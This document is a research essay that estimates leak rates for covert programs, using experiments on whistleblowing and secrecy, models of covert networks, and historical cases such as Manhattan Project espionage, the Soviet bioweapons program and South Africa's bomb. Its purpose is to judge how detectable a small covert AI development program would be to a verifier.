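In the volunteer's dilemma, the person who acts also benefits, but many whistleblowers expect nothing for themselves. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment designed to separate acting for personal gain from acting without it. A proposer divides a pot of money among several other players. Some of them, the insiders, know how large the pot is. The rest, the outsiders, do not, but they can reject an offer they think is unfair.

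When the pot is small, outsiders may reject a fair offer because it looks stingy, so insiders have a financial reason to reveal the size of the pot. When the pot is large and the proposer keeps too much of it, an insider would speak only out of concern for the outsiders. The working version of *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* reports that insiders who stood to gain did not leave speaking up to others, even though they would have earned more by doing so. It reports that insiders with purely altruistic motives did leave it to others, and that the effect was severe.

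For a covert program, the result suggests that group size affects some leaks more than others. A scientist who sells documents to a foreign intelligence service has no reason to wait for a colleague to do it, so the rate of such leaks per person should not depend much on the size of the program. A scientist who wants to warn the world may expect one of 3,000 colleagues to do it and stay silent. If most leakers act out of conscience, a small research core would leak at a higher rate per person than a large program, and automation would reduce the risk by less than the drop in headcount suggests. The experiment involved small groups and modest sums, so it can't be used to estimate how much less.

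### How often people pass on other people's secrets

Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, studied how often people reveal secrets in ordinary life. They asked about 150 people which of 20 kinds of secret, from theft and infidelity to a planned surprise, they had learned about somebody they knew, and whether they had told anyone. The participants had learned 2,064 secrets and revealed 30% of them. Another 152 people reported on secrets that the person concerned had confided in them directly, and they had revealed 475 of 1,843 (26%).

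These rates are far above any plausible leak rate for a state secret. If each of 30 people had a 26% chance of talking, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be about 1 in 8,000 (own arithmetic). Most of these disclosures were probably harmless, and telling a friend about a colleague's affair, unlike leaking a state secret, does not risk prison. But a foreign intelligence service needs only one person who habitually confides in the wrong friend. Security services must therefore lower the ordinary rate by a very large factor through selection, training and threats, and a verifier cannot observe how well this has worked.

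Salerno and Slepian also studied why people reveal secrets. In one hypothetical scenario, 34% of participants said they would reveal a friend's secret if they considered it morally wrong, compared with 14% if they did not. Across the studies, people who were more outraged by a secret were more likely to want to punish the person who kept it, and those who wanted to punish were more willing to tell. People were also more willing to reveal a misdeed that nobody had yet punished. In the everyday data, each additional point on a ten-point scale of wrongness raised the odds that a person had revealed a secret by 9%.

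When someone had confided the secret directly, participants who judged it more immoral were not more likely overall to have revealed it. Outrage still made them more likely to tell, but something else offset that effect, and Salerno and Slepian suspect it was loyalty to the person who had trusted them. Members of a covert program feel a similar conflict if they think the work is dangerous but like their colleagues. Such loyalty is probably stronger in a team of 30 who know one another than among 3,000 people who mostly don't, which would lower the leak rate as the group shrinks. No experiment has tested this for state secrets.

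*The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018) found that the more a confided secret overlapped with people's own social network, the more they had to conceal it and the more burdened they felt. It also found that being confided in makes people feel closer to the confider. Both effects could be strong in a small program whose members work and live together.

### What ten euros can show about prison

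Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, divide research on whistleblowing into hypothetical scenarios, recollections of past events, staged situations and economic games, each with its own weaknesses. An advantage of games is that the researcher decides who is in which group, whereas real organizations of different sizes also differ in other ways. A program of 30 will have chosen its members more carefully than a program of 3,000, so a historian who found fewer leaks per person in small programs could not tell whether size or selection was responsible. Kopányi-Peuker assigned people to groups at random, so only size and cost could explain any systematic difference between her groups.

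But we cannot estimate the leak rate from a game about €10. About a fifth of her subjects volunteered, most of them against their financial interest, but few people would accept 20 years in prison for a principle. She found that the higher cost reduced volunteering only in groups of three, but the effect of a rise from €5 to €8 is weak evidence about the effect of a rise from €8 to the loss of one's freedom. Her subjects were also strangers with no shared loyalty, no security training and no fear of retaliation against their families. Researchers cannot close this gap, for the ethical reasons Ross gave. For the same reason, Salerno and Slepian, who recruited American adults online rather than students, had to rely on participants' memories of real secrets.

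The laboratory finding most likely to carry over to a covert program is that people did not adjust to group size as the equilibrium predicts. The equilibrium requires them to reduce their own chance of speaking in exact proportion to the number of others who might speak, and they did not do this even when they had just read the rules and knew the size of their group. Members of a covert program usually could not know its size, because compartmentalization hides it from them.

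### What one member can reveal about the others

Game theorists have also studied how much damage a single exposure does to a secret group. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) examines how terrorist organizations are structured and how to disrupt them. It represents an organization as a graph, with people as points and lines between those who communicate. More lines make coordination easier, but each exposed member can then lead investigators to more of the others. The paper treats the choice of structure as a bargain between secrecy and efficiency.

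The best compromise depends on how members are exposed. In the 2008 working paper, if every member is equally likely to be exposed, it is either a star, in which one central person talks to everyone else, or a complete graph, in which everyone talks to everyone. The choice between them depends on how likely an outsider is to detect communication between members. If members who hold more information are more likely to be exposed, the best structures resemble cells. In a later paper, *On heterogeneous covert networks*, the same approach explained most aspects of the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, although some contacts had carried more risk than others.

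In these models, some leaks are worth more to a verifier than others. In a star of 30 people, the central person can name 29 others and everyone else can name one. In a complete graph, everyone can name all 29 others. A research team of 30 that discusses its results every day is close to a complete graph, so one defector could identify the whole research core and describe the work. A defector from a program of 3,000 might know a few dozen colleagues and one part of the project. Automation would make leaks rarer, but a verifier would learn more from each leak by a core researcher.

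The models leave out how one disclosure changes the behavior of others. A defection could frighten the remaining members into silence, or it could persuade them that the secret is lost anyway and that they should talk while they can still get leniency. Neither reaction changes the chance of a first leak. But the second would give a verifier corroboration, which it needs when the first source has only a verbal account.

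### When a few people carry most of the risk

The differences between individuals that Goeree and his coauthors found are another reason not to assume that everyone has the same leak rate. If a few people are much more likely to talk than everyone else, who leaves a program matters more than how many leave.

As an invented example, suppose that 30 of the 3,000 people in a program (1%) each have a leak rate of 1 in 50, and the other 2,970 each have a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 30 people would cause about two-thirds of expected leaks. The table gives the results over three years (own arithmetic).

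| Group | Average number of leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,500 chosen at random | 1.35 | 74% |
| 2,970, without the riskiest 1% | 0.89 | 59% |
| 30 chosen at random | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| 30, none of them high-risk | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 30, three of them high-risk | 0.19 | 17% |

Losing the riskiest 1% of the group reduces the risk of a leak more than losing half the group. Once the program has shrunk to 30 people, the chance of a leak is 17% if three of them are high-risk and 0.9% if not.

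Nobody knows which of the last three rows is closest to the truth. Machiavelli's argument about recruitment supports the row with no high-risk members, and the possibility that researchers fear what they are building supports the row with three of them. A state could not easily exclude high-risk people, because security services have trouble recognizing them in advance. Someone who was loyal when the program started may change their mind after a divorce, a quarrel with a superior, or a frightening experimental result.

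The bystander effect helps a verifier slightly, because it makes people in small groups somewhat more likely to speak. The laboratory evidence suggests it would turn a hundredfold reduction in expected leaks into perhaps a sixty- or seventyfold one, and the effect would be weaker if most leaks come from conscience. Who the state selects could matter much more, in either direction. In the example above, cutting 3,000 people to 30 reduces expected leaks 300-fold if the state excludes everyone high-risk, but only 14-fold if one in ten of the remaining people is high-risk. A reasonable starting assumption is therefore that expected leaks fall roughly in proportion to headcount, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of several either way. Under almost any of these assumptions, a program of a few dozen people is much less likely to leak than one of thousands. The exception is Diekmann's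 equilibrium, which people did not follow in the laboratory.

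## Atomic espionage in the Manhattan Project

The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The Soviet Union was an ally, but its intelligence services had at least four sources in the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians have since named these sources and found records of how many people the project employed. The case therefore gives a better estimate of a leak rate than the scandals Grimes used, where nobody knows how many people knew the secret.

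### Half a million workers, a few thousand who knew

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report that Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Many stayed only briefly. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about 20% of construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The report's graph of employment shows "a couple thousand people at most" at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The graph covers contractors' employees, so it may leave out soldiers who worked there as technicians.

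Very few of the half million knew what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered compartmentalization the heart of security. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army organized workers into small teams that could not discuss one another's work, and it divided up plant blueprints so that any one person would learn as little as possible from them. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At the plant that enriched uranium with electromagnets, officials gave workers a plausible but misleading account of the process and its product.

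The only published figure for how many people knew comes from a *Life* magazine article of the period, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 20 Coolest Facts About the Manhattan Project* (2025) summarizes. The article estimated that a few dozen people knew the full extent of the project, a few thousand more knew the work involved atoms, and the rest knew nothing. This is a journalist's guess, reported second-hand, and the few dozen undercounts the people who could have leaked the secret, because someone could have revealed that the United States was building an atomic bomb without knowing the full extent of the work. Those who could have done so included the scientists at Los Alamos and many of its technicians, senior scientists in Chicago and Berkeley, Army officers, some company executives and a few politicians. A total of 3,000 to 5,000 people, or 2 to 4% of the peak workforce, seems reasonable,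 but no record confirms it.

Some people at Los Alamos did not know they were working on an atomic bomb. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, testified after the war that he learned it from his wife, who had heard it from her brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet agent.

### Why Los Alamos was partly exempt

*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, explains why Groves's rules did not suit the laboratory. Its scientists had to solve problems they could not list in advance, and finish by the time the factories had produced enough uranium or plutonium. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers therefore needed to talk freely. The Army instead put the laboratory on an isolated mesa with few roads, partly so that secrets would not spread through the staff's friends and colleagues elsewhere.

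In June 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, set out what Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes as a middle ground between the full exchange that most scientists wanted and Groves's strict limits. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific colloquia, but this openness applied only to the top scientists and did not extend outside the laboratory. Carr, a Los Alamos historian, writes in *Oscar Seborer* (2020) that members of the scientific staff had broad access, while everyone else received only the information they needed for their tasks. Only named people could exchange information with the Chicago laboratory, and only on agreed subjects.

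Compartmentalization also slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that, without it, the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because the policy depressed him. A research core of 30 people could avoid these problems by sharing everything internally.

### The sources inside the project

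The Soviet Union first learned about the bomb from Britain. In 1941 a British government committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and that autumn a Soviet source in London, usually identified as the civil servant John Cairncross, passed its findings to Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and was working on the British bomb project, also offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1941. Hawkins and colleagues list Fuchs among the scientists whose results the Americans used when they planned their own bomb work in June 1942. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, so the Soviet Union had a source in bomb research before the laboratory existed.

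The table lists the confirmed sources at Los Alamos, along with George Koval, who worked at other sites.

| Source | Position | What he passed on | How he began | How he was found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist, from the British team | Design of the plutonium bomb, uranium enrichment | Offered himself in 1941 | Confessed in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | Information on the plutonium bomb | Offered himself in 1944 | Decoded cables, made public in 1995 |
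| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Shapes of the explosive charges | Recruited through his wife and Julius Rosenberg in 1944 | Arrested in June 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | Unknown; he worked on the detonating circuit | Recruited through a family friend | FBI informant in 1955, made public in 2019 |
| George Koval | Army health physicist at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Plant layouts, work on polonium | Soviet military intelligence sent him to the United States | Made public in 2007 |

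These men differed greatly in what they could reveal. Fuchs attended meetings across the laboratory's divisions and had also worked on the design of a uranium enrichment plant. Carr considers him by far the most damaging spy, and quotes Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet bomb scientist, who thought all Soviet people should be grateful to him. In 2020 *The New York Times* suggested that Seborer had known more than the other three. Carr rejects this because Seborer probably had access only to what his own groups were doing. Compartmentalization therefore seems to have limited how much a technician could reveal about the design. It did much less to stop him from revealing that the bomb existed, which is what a verifier would most need to know.

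Ideology was the main motive. Fuchs was a communist, and Hall said decades later that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Greenglass also held communist views, but he took money too. Seborer came from a family of communists. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), the article that identified him, links his recruitment to Isidore Needleman, a friend of his brother and a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York. Koval's biographer told The Times of Israel that Koval acted partly from idealism and partly to protect his family (*'He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance'*).

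Luck also played a part. The US Army drafted Koval and sent him to Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, where he had a top-secret clearance. The historian Robert S. Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, called this "a lucky hit" for Soviet military intelligence. In June 1945 Koval moved to Dayton, Ohio, where scientists were producing polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction.

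American counterintelligence had more success at other laboratories. In October 1942 a Communist Party leader on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley to keep his job to learn about the secret work. By early 1943 the FBI and the Army had discovered that employees there were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco, and the laboratory dismissed the suspects. In 1944 the FBI found that a Soviet agent had obtained technical information from employees of the Chicago laboratory. The description fits Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom Klehr and Haynes discuss. Investigators had watched Adams meet a Chicago scientist, but he escaped surveillance and left the country.

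The Army missed the Soviet sources at Los Alamos, but the Berkeley and Chicago cases show that the New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) goes too far in describing a huge blind spot about the Soviet Union. The project's internal history wrongly claimed that quick action had kept spies from obtaining any substantial amount of information, as Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

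### How investigators found them

Investigators found the spies largely through *Venona*, an American project to decode Soviet intelligence cables sent between 1940 and 1948. The cables led them to Fuchs, who confessed in Britain in early 1950. Three months later the FBI arrested his courier, Harry Gold, who had also collected material from Greenglass. Gold led investigators to Greenglass, and Greenglass led them to Rosenberg. In the covert-network terms of the previous section, Gold was the link that let investigators trace one source from another.

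Hall and Seborer were outside this chain, and neither went to prison. Prosecutors never charged Hall, although decoded cables pointed to him, partly because using the cables in court would have revealed the codebreaking. In the early 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers published memoirs that described an invented spy called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes call this disinformation to protect Hall, who was still alive. An intelligence service may therefore conceal a source for half a century after the secret has lost its value.

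The codebreakers never deciphered a cable about Seborer's group. The FBI learned of him through Jack Childs, an informant in the American Communist Party. In 1955 Needleman wrote Seborer's name on a piece of paper for Childs, added that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper. Seborer had left the United States in 1951. The FBI kept the case secret, partly to protect Childs, and historians pieced it together from released files more than 60 years later. The public did not know about Koval until Russia's president honored him in November 2007, the year after his death, according to Cold War Patriots' *George Koval, Russian Spy* (2019).

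### A leak rate for Los Alamos

If 2,000 people had worked at Los Alamos throughout the 2.4 years from April 1943 to August 1945, they would have accumulated 4,800 person-years. Four confirmed spies among them give a leak rate of about 830 in a million per person-year, roughly 200 times the PRISM rate of 4 in a million that Grimes used. The table shows how the result changes with the headcount (own arithmetic).

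| People counted | Person-years | Spies | Leak rate | Compared with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, average of 1,000 as it grew | 2,400 | 4 | 1,670 in a million | 400 times |
| Los Alamos, 2,000 throughout | 4,800 | 4 | 830 in a million | 200 times |
| Los Alamos, 4,000 to allow for uncounted soldiers | 9,600 | 4 | 420 in a million | 100 times |
| Whole project at its peak size, including Koval | 300,000 | 5 | 17 in a million | 4 times |

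With only four spies in 4,800 person-years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 230 to 2,100 per million person-years. The true rate could also be higher because some spies may remain unidentified, and Klehr and Haynes write only of "at least four". The rate would be lower if the count included only people who turned to espionage after they arrived. Fuchs was already a Soviet source, and Klehr and Haynes report circumstantial evidence that Seborer's group had worked for Soviet military intelligence before 1945. Excluding both men would halve the rate. A verifier should still count them, because an informed person who already works for a foreign service is as useful to the verifier as one who changes sides later.

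The last row shows that much of the gap comes from who is counted. Grimes included the whole staff of the NSA, and the same method applied to the Manhattan Project gives a rate of 17 in a million. Counting only Los Alamos raises that rate about 50-fold. The rest of the gap probably exists because the rates measure different things. The PRISM rate is based on a disclosure that convinced the public, while the Los Alamos rate is based on spies who secretly told one foreign government.

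The Soviet Union was also looking for sources. It had many diplomats and trade officials in the United States, and American communists helped them find people doing secret work. The staff of Los Alamos had the knowledge Moscow wanted most, so recruiters had good reason to concentrate on them. Because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany alongside the United States, a communist scientist could tell himself that he was helping an ally.

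Groves knowingly accepted some of the risk because he was short of scientists. He appointed Oppenheimer despite his past communist associations and called him "absolutely essential to the project". Wellerstein describes a similar decision in 1942, when Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organizer of wartime science, overruled the Navy's refusal to clear the physicist Arthur Compton. Bush reasoned that scientists who already knew about fission were safer inside the project, bound by a secrecy oath and under observation. He thought the government might eventually need to bring in practically every physicist with relevant knowledge. An automated program would need far fewer scarce experts, so its leaders could more easily turn away anyone they distrusted.

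### What the public and Congress learned

Smaller leaks were frequent. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the project's internal history. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage, and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

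If the project had employed its peak workforce for two years, 1,500 leaks would be about 6 per 1,000 person-years, roughly seven times the rate of confirmed spying at Los Alamos (own arithmetic). Most of these leaks could not have exposed the project because the people who talked usually knew too little.

Newspapers also came close to exposing the project. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and several Tennessee papers quoted an official who said that a plant in Tennessee was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. Wellerstein told WQXR, a New York radio station, that a *Cleveland Press* reporter collected local rumors and wrote about a "forbidden city" of scientists near Santa Fe in March 1944. The government's Office of Censorship asked editors to withdraw the 1943 stories, and most of the press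 cooperated voluntarily. Groves had at first feared that asking editors not to mention atomic energy would do more harm than good, presumably because they would learn from the request that the subject mattered.

Congress learned little more than the press. Project leaders briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June, because they needed at least $600 million for the next year. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel demanded an explanation. He had heard that scientists had persuaded the president to pay for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin. He threatened to oppose the budget and air the rumors, but gave way after colleagues promised him a visit to the sites. According to Wellerstein, project leaders feared Congress because it could cut their funding, whereas the Germans probably couldn't have stopped the project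 even if they had known about it. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Stalin is said to have known about the project long before Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945.

Outsiders could also work out the secret without a leak. In early 1945 a group of visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Groves's staff tried to find out who had told them about it, but the scientists claimed that any technically trained person could have deduced what the plant was for.

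### A verifier with its own sources

Germany had as much reason as the Soviet Union to learn about the bomb, but in early 1944 project leaders reported finding no espionage by Germany or its allies. Many of the leading scientists had fled the Nazis, and German intelligence had no American political movement comparable to the Communist Party to help it find recruits. The leak rate was therefore high for the Soviet Union and close to zero for Germany, though the secret and the security system were the same.

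A state that monitors an AI agreement would have to judge which of the two services it resembles. If it has contacts and sympathizers among the other side's researchers, the Los Alamos rate may be a fair guide. At that rate, 830 in a million per person per year, the chance of a leak over three years would be about 7% for 30 people, 56% for 330 and more than 99% for 3,000 (own arithmetic). If the other side's researchers regard the state as an enemy, these figures are too high. Fear of advanced AI might replace communism as a motive, but nobody has tested whether it would lead people to help a foreign government.

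Soviet intelligence also had advantages that a verifier could not expect to match fully. Fuchs and Koval were working for it before they joined the project, and Hall found his own way to Soviet officials in New York. A verifier would similarly benefit from having sources among AI researchers before a program goes into hiding, because reaching people inside it later would be much harder. But a small program would include fewer of these sources. If 1 in 500 researchers were already a source, as 4 of 2,000 were at Los Alamos, a random group of 30 would include at least one about 6% of the time (own arithmetic). Careful selection would reduce that chance further.

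A verifier would need less information than the Soviet Union, which needed detailed designs to copy the bomb. The verifier would mainly need to know that a program exists and where it is, and a technician with Seborer's limited access could have provided that. The violator might also fail to notice the leak, as the Army did at Los Alamos, and leave the source in place long enough for the verifier to check the information against other evidence.

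## Leaks from other secret state programs

The United States hid the Manhattan Project from an enemy during a war. A covert AI program would have more in common with weapons programs that states have hidden in peacetime. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons that a treaty forbade. South Africa built nuclear weapons with a few hundred people. Syria built a nuclear reactor that Israel seems to have identified through an official's computer. The Soviet and South African cases allow a rough estimate of the leak rate, but the Syrian case does not because the number of people who knew about the reactor is unknown.

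### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, took effect in March 1975. It included no inspections, because the United States and the Soviet Union had removed them from the British draft. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention.

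The best figures for the size of the Soviet biological weapons program come from a defector. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that for four years he was first deputy director of Biopreparat, the program's nominally civilian arm, where he oversaw about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He put the whole program at more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, give 65,000, including support staff.

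Alibek left in 1992, but the first defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, whom a University of Maryland (2013) presentation lists as the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes. In late October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for 14.6 years, he went to the British embassy in Paris while visiting France and asked for asylum. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the defection to March. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

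Both services already had an estimate, and they had had warnings for a decade. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter, and at least 68 people died. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how the news got out. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet emigrants printed a vague report, and a CIA report passed on an emigrant's account of 40 to 60 deaths at a biological warfare institute. After more detailed stories appeared in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, which they had held for months without examining properly. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defense minister.

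Even then, people disagreed about what it meant. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* of March 1980, since declassified, records an interagency committee's view that the Soviet Union very probably still had an active weapons program at the Sverdlovsk plant. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence, and he doubted the sources, most of them second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident had noticed nothing unusual. As late as 1989, Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind only after Russia let him investigate in the city in 1992 and 1993.

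A second warning came from scientists. In 1984 *The Wall Street Journal* ran a series in which Soviet emigrants described a program to create new weapons through genetic engineering. Kucewicz (1985), in *Word From Behind the Iron Curtain*, added the account of a West European scientist who had attended a conference in Moscow that June. Soviet colleagues, speaking to him outdoors or in crowds so that the KGB could not listen, confirmed the basic facts in the series. By then the newspaper had interviewed more than a dozen former members of the Soviet scientific community who agreed that the program existed.

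These accounts were mostly right. They named Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and almost all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas later interviewed described him as the person who had won political support for the program. One defector also had the impression that the work had run into trouble and not yet produced a new weapon. Leitenberg confirms that as late as 1990 the Soviet stockpiles held only conventional strains. But few of the newspaper's sources would let it print their names, and the men in Moscow had not worked on the program themselves, so a skeptical reader in 1984 had little to check.

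Pasechnik's defection did not end the program either. The United States and Britain protested in March 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more times between May 1990 and July 1991 that senior officials pressed Soviet leaders to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the program, repeatedly denied that it existed. American, British and Soviet teams inspected some facilities in 1991, but Alibek says the Soviet side covered up the evidence as best it could. Russia admitted to the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

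### South Africa's bomb

According to an account by the Institute for Science and International Security, South African researchers began enriching uranium secretly in a small warehouse in Pretoria in the 1960s. As more organizations and individuals learned of the work, the government concluded that it could no longer hide it. In 1970 it announced an enrichment plant and said its purpose was commercial. It did not disclose its nuclear weapons program until 1993.

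The weapons work started with three engineers, who did the early research on ballistics and implosion theory. In 1972 and 1973 a small team used a propulsion laboratory in the Cape Province, and an official of Armscor, the state weapons company, doubts that the laboratory's managers knew what the team was doing. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved developing a nuclear explosive and an underground test site. Workers finished two shafts in the Kalahari Desert in 1976 and 1977.

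The discovery of its test site exposed South Africa's nuclear program. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the site, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), and he sent a similar letter to the British prime minister on August 8. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* says that a Soviet satellite had found the site a week earlier, and that the Americans seem to have had similar images but had not told the British. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it abandoned the site.

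There was also a human source. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, was passing secrets to Soviet military intelligence. Accounts differ on whether he or the satellite came first:

- The Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa* says that the satellite images tipped off the Soviets and that Gerhardt then confirmed the finding on the ground.
- Nongqai, a South African publication and a weaker source, says that he talked his way into a visit to the site and that his report led the Soviets to move a satellite over it.
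- Gerhardt himself told the Institute that a Russian had described a meeting in 1976 at which Soviet officials showed the Americans evidence of the program and asked for help in stopping it.

Dieter Gerhardt died in July 2026. In AFIO's obituary, *Dieter Gerhardt* (2026), his widow complains that many supposedly authoritative accounts of him are full of mistakes, so the question may never have a clear answer.

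Other agents besides Gerhardt had access. According to the South African spy chief Niël Barnard, cited by the Wilson Center, a Polish intelligence officer worked as an engineer at Armscor for nearly fifteen years. South African counterintelligence watched him for the last four of those years and fed him misleading information before expelling him. The Sunday Times (2019) describes a KGB officer, Alexei Kozlov, who posed as a German businessman to collect information on the nuclear weapons. South Africa caught him two years before Gerhardt's arrest.

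As in the Soviet case, exposure did not stop the program. South Africa gave up the test but continued the program for another twelve years and built seven weapons. President F. W. de Klerk ordered a halt after taking office in 1989, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. A large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal then made inspectors suspect past weapons work, and Western intelligence told them about a building where the weapons team had carried out a critical experiment. The inspectors had to keep their findings confidential, but details reached the press almost at once. De Klerk admitted in March 1993 that South Africa had built the weapons, after months of accusations in the newspapers and from the African National Congress.

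### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American officials said it had been a nuclear reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Satellite photographs could show the building but not what was inside.

Journalists have published two versions of how Israel found out about Syria's reactor. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that agents copied plans and photographs from a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in late 2006. David Makovsky reported in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in March 2007 and copied photographs of the building's interior from his computer. In both versions, files copied from an official's computer exposed the reactor, and no insider chose to talk.

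This was theft rather than a leak, unless the official's carelessness counts as an accidental disclosure. The number of people in a program still matters for such thefts, because everyone who carries documents home or abroad gives a foreign intelligence service another computer to search, even if they are loyal. A leak rate that counts only people who talk therefore understates how much a verifier can learn from the people in a program.

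### The rates compared

The table gives the person-years before each program's first known leak (own arithmetic). The Soviet program appears four times because its total depends on who counts as informed and which event counts as the first leak. For South Africa, I assumed a headcount of 300, a middle reading of the usual description of "a few hundred" people.

| Program | People | Years | First known leak | Who learned | Person-years per leak |
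|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet program, all staff | 60,000 | 14.6 | Pasechnik's defection, 1989 | British and American intelligence | 880,000 |
| Soviet program, all staff | 60,000 | 9.1 | Emigrants' accounts, 1984 | The public | 550,000 |
| Biopreparat only | 32,000 | 14.6 | Pasechnik's defection, 1989 | British and American intelligence | 470,000 |
| Biopreparat's experts on deadly pathogens | 1,000 to 2,000 | 14.6 | Pasechnik's defection, 1989 | British and American intelligence | 15,000 to 29,000 |
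| South Africa, from approval | 300 (assumed) | 3 | Gerhardt's report on the test site, by 1977 | Soviet military intelligence | 900 |

The first row corresponds to a leak rate of about 1 in a million per year and the last to about 1,100 in a million. South Africa's rate is close to that of Los Alamos, which had one spy for every 1,200 person-years. The Soviet rate for all staff is lower than the PRISM rate that Grimes used.

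The Soviet program had 60,000 people, 200 times as many as South Africa's. South Africa's secret lasted about three years, so if people in both programs had leaked at the same rate, the Soviet secret should have lasted less than a week. It lasted 14.6 years, or 4.6 if the rumors about Sverdlovsk count as a leak. Either most of the 60,000 did not know enough to leak, or those who did were far less likely to leak than people in the South African program.

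Each program counts as having leaked once, so its leak rate is 1 divided by its person-years. A program with more people therefore gets a lower rate unless its leak came proportionally earlier. This makes the lower rates of large programs weak evidence that their members keep secrets better, as the bystander effect would suggest.

A single leak also gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 130 in a million for the 2,000 Soviet pathogen experts and about 28 to 4,100 in a million for South Africa (own arithmetic). The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the gap that remains once the Soviet count includes only specialists.

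### Programs with no known leak

A program that has never leaked has no leak rate to put in such a table, but the absence of leaks still sets an upper limit on the rate. In the constant-rate model, the chance that n person-years pass without a leak is exp(−pn), where p is the leak rate per person-year. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the chance of no leaks less than 5%. The chance is 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 2.996, so the highest leak rate not ruled out is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

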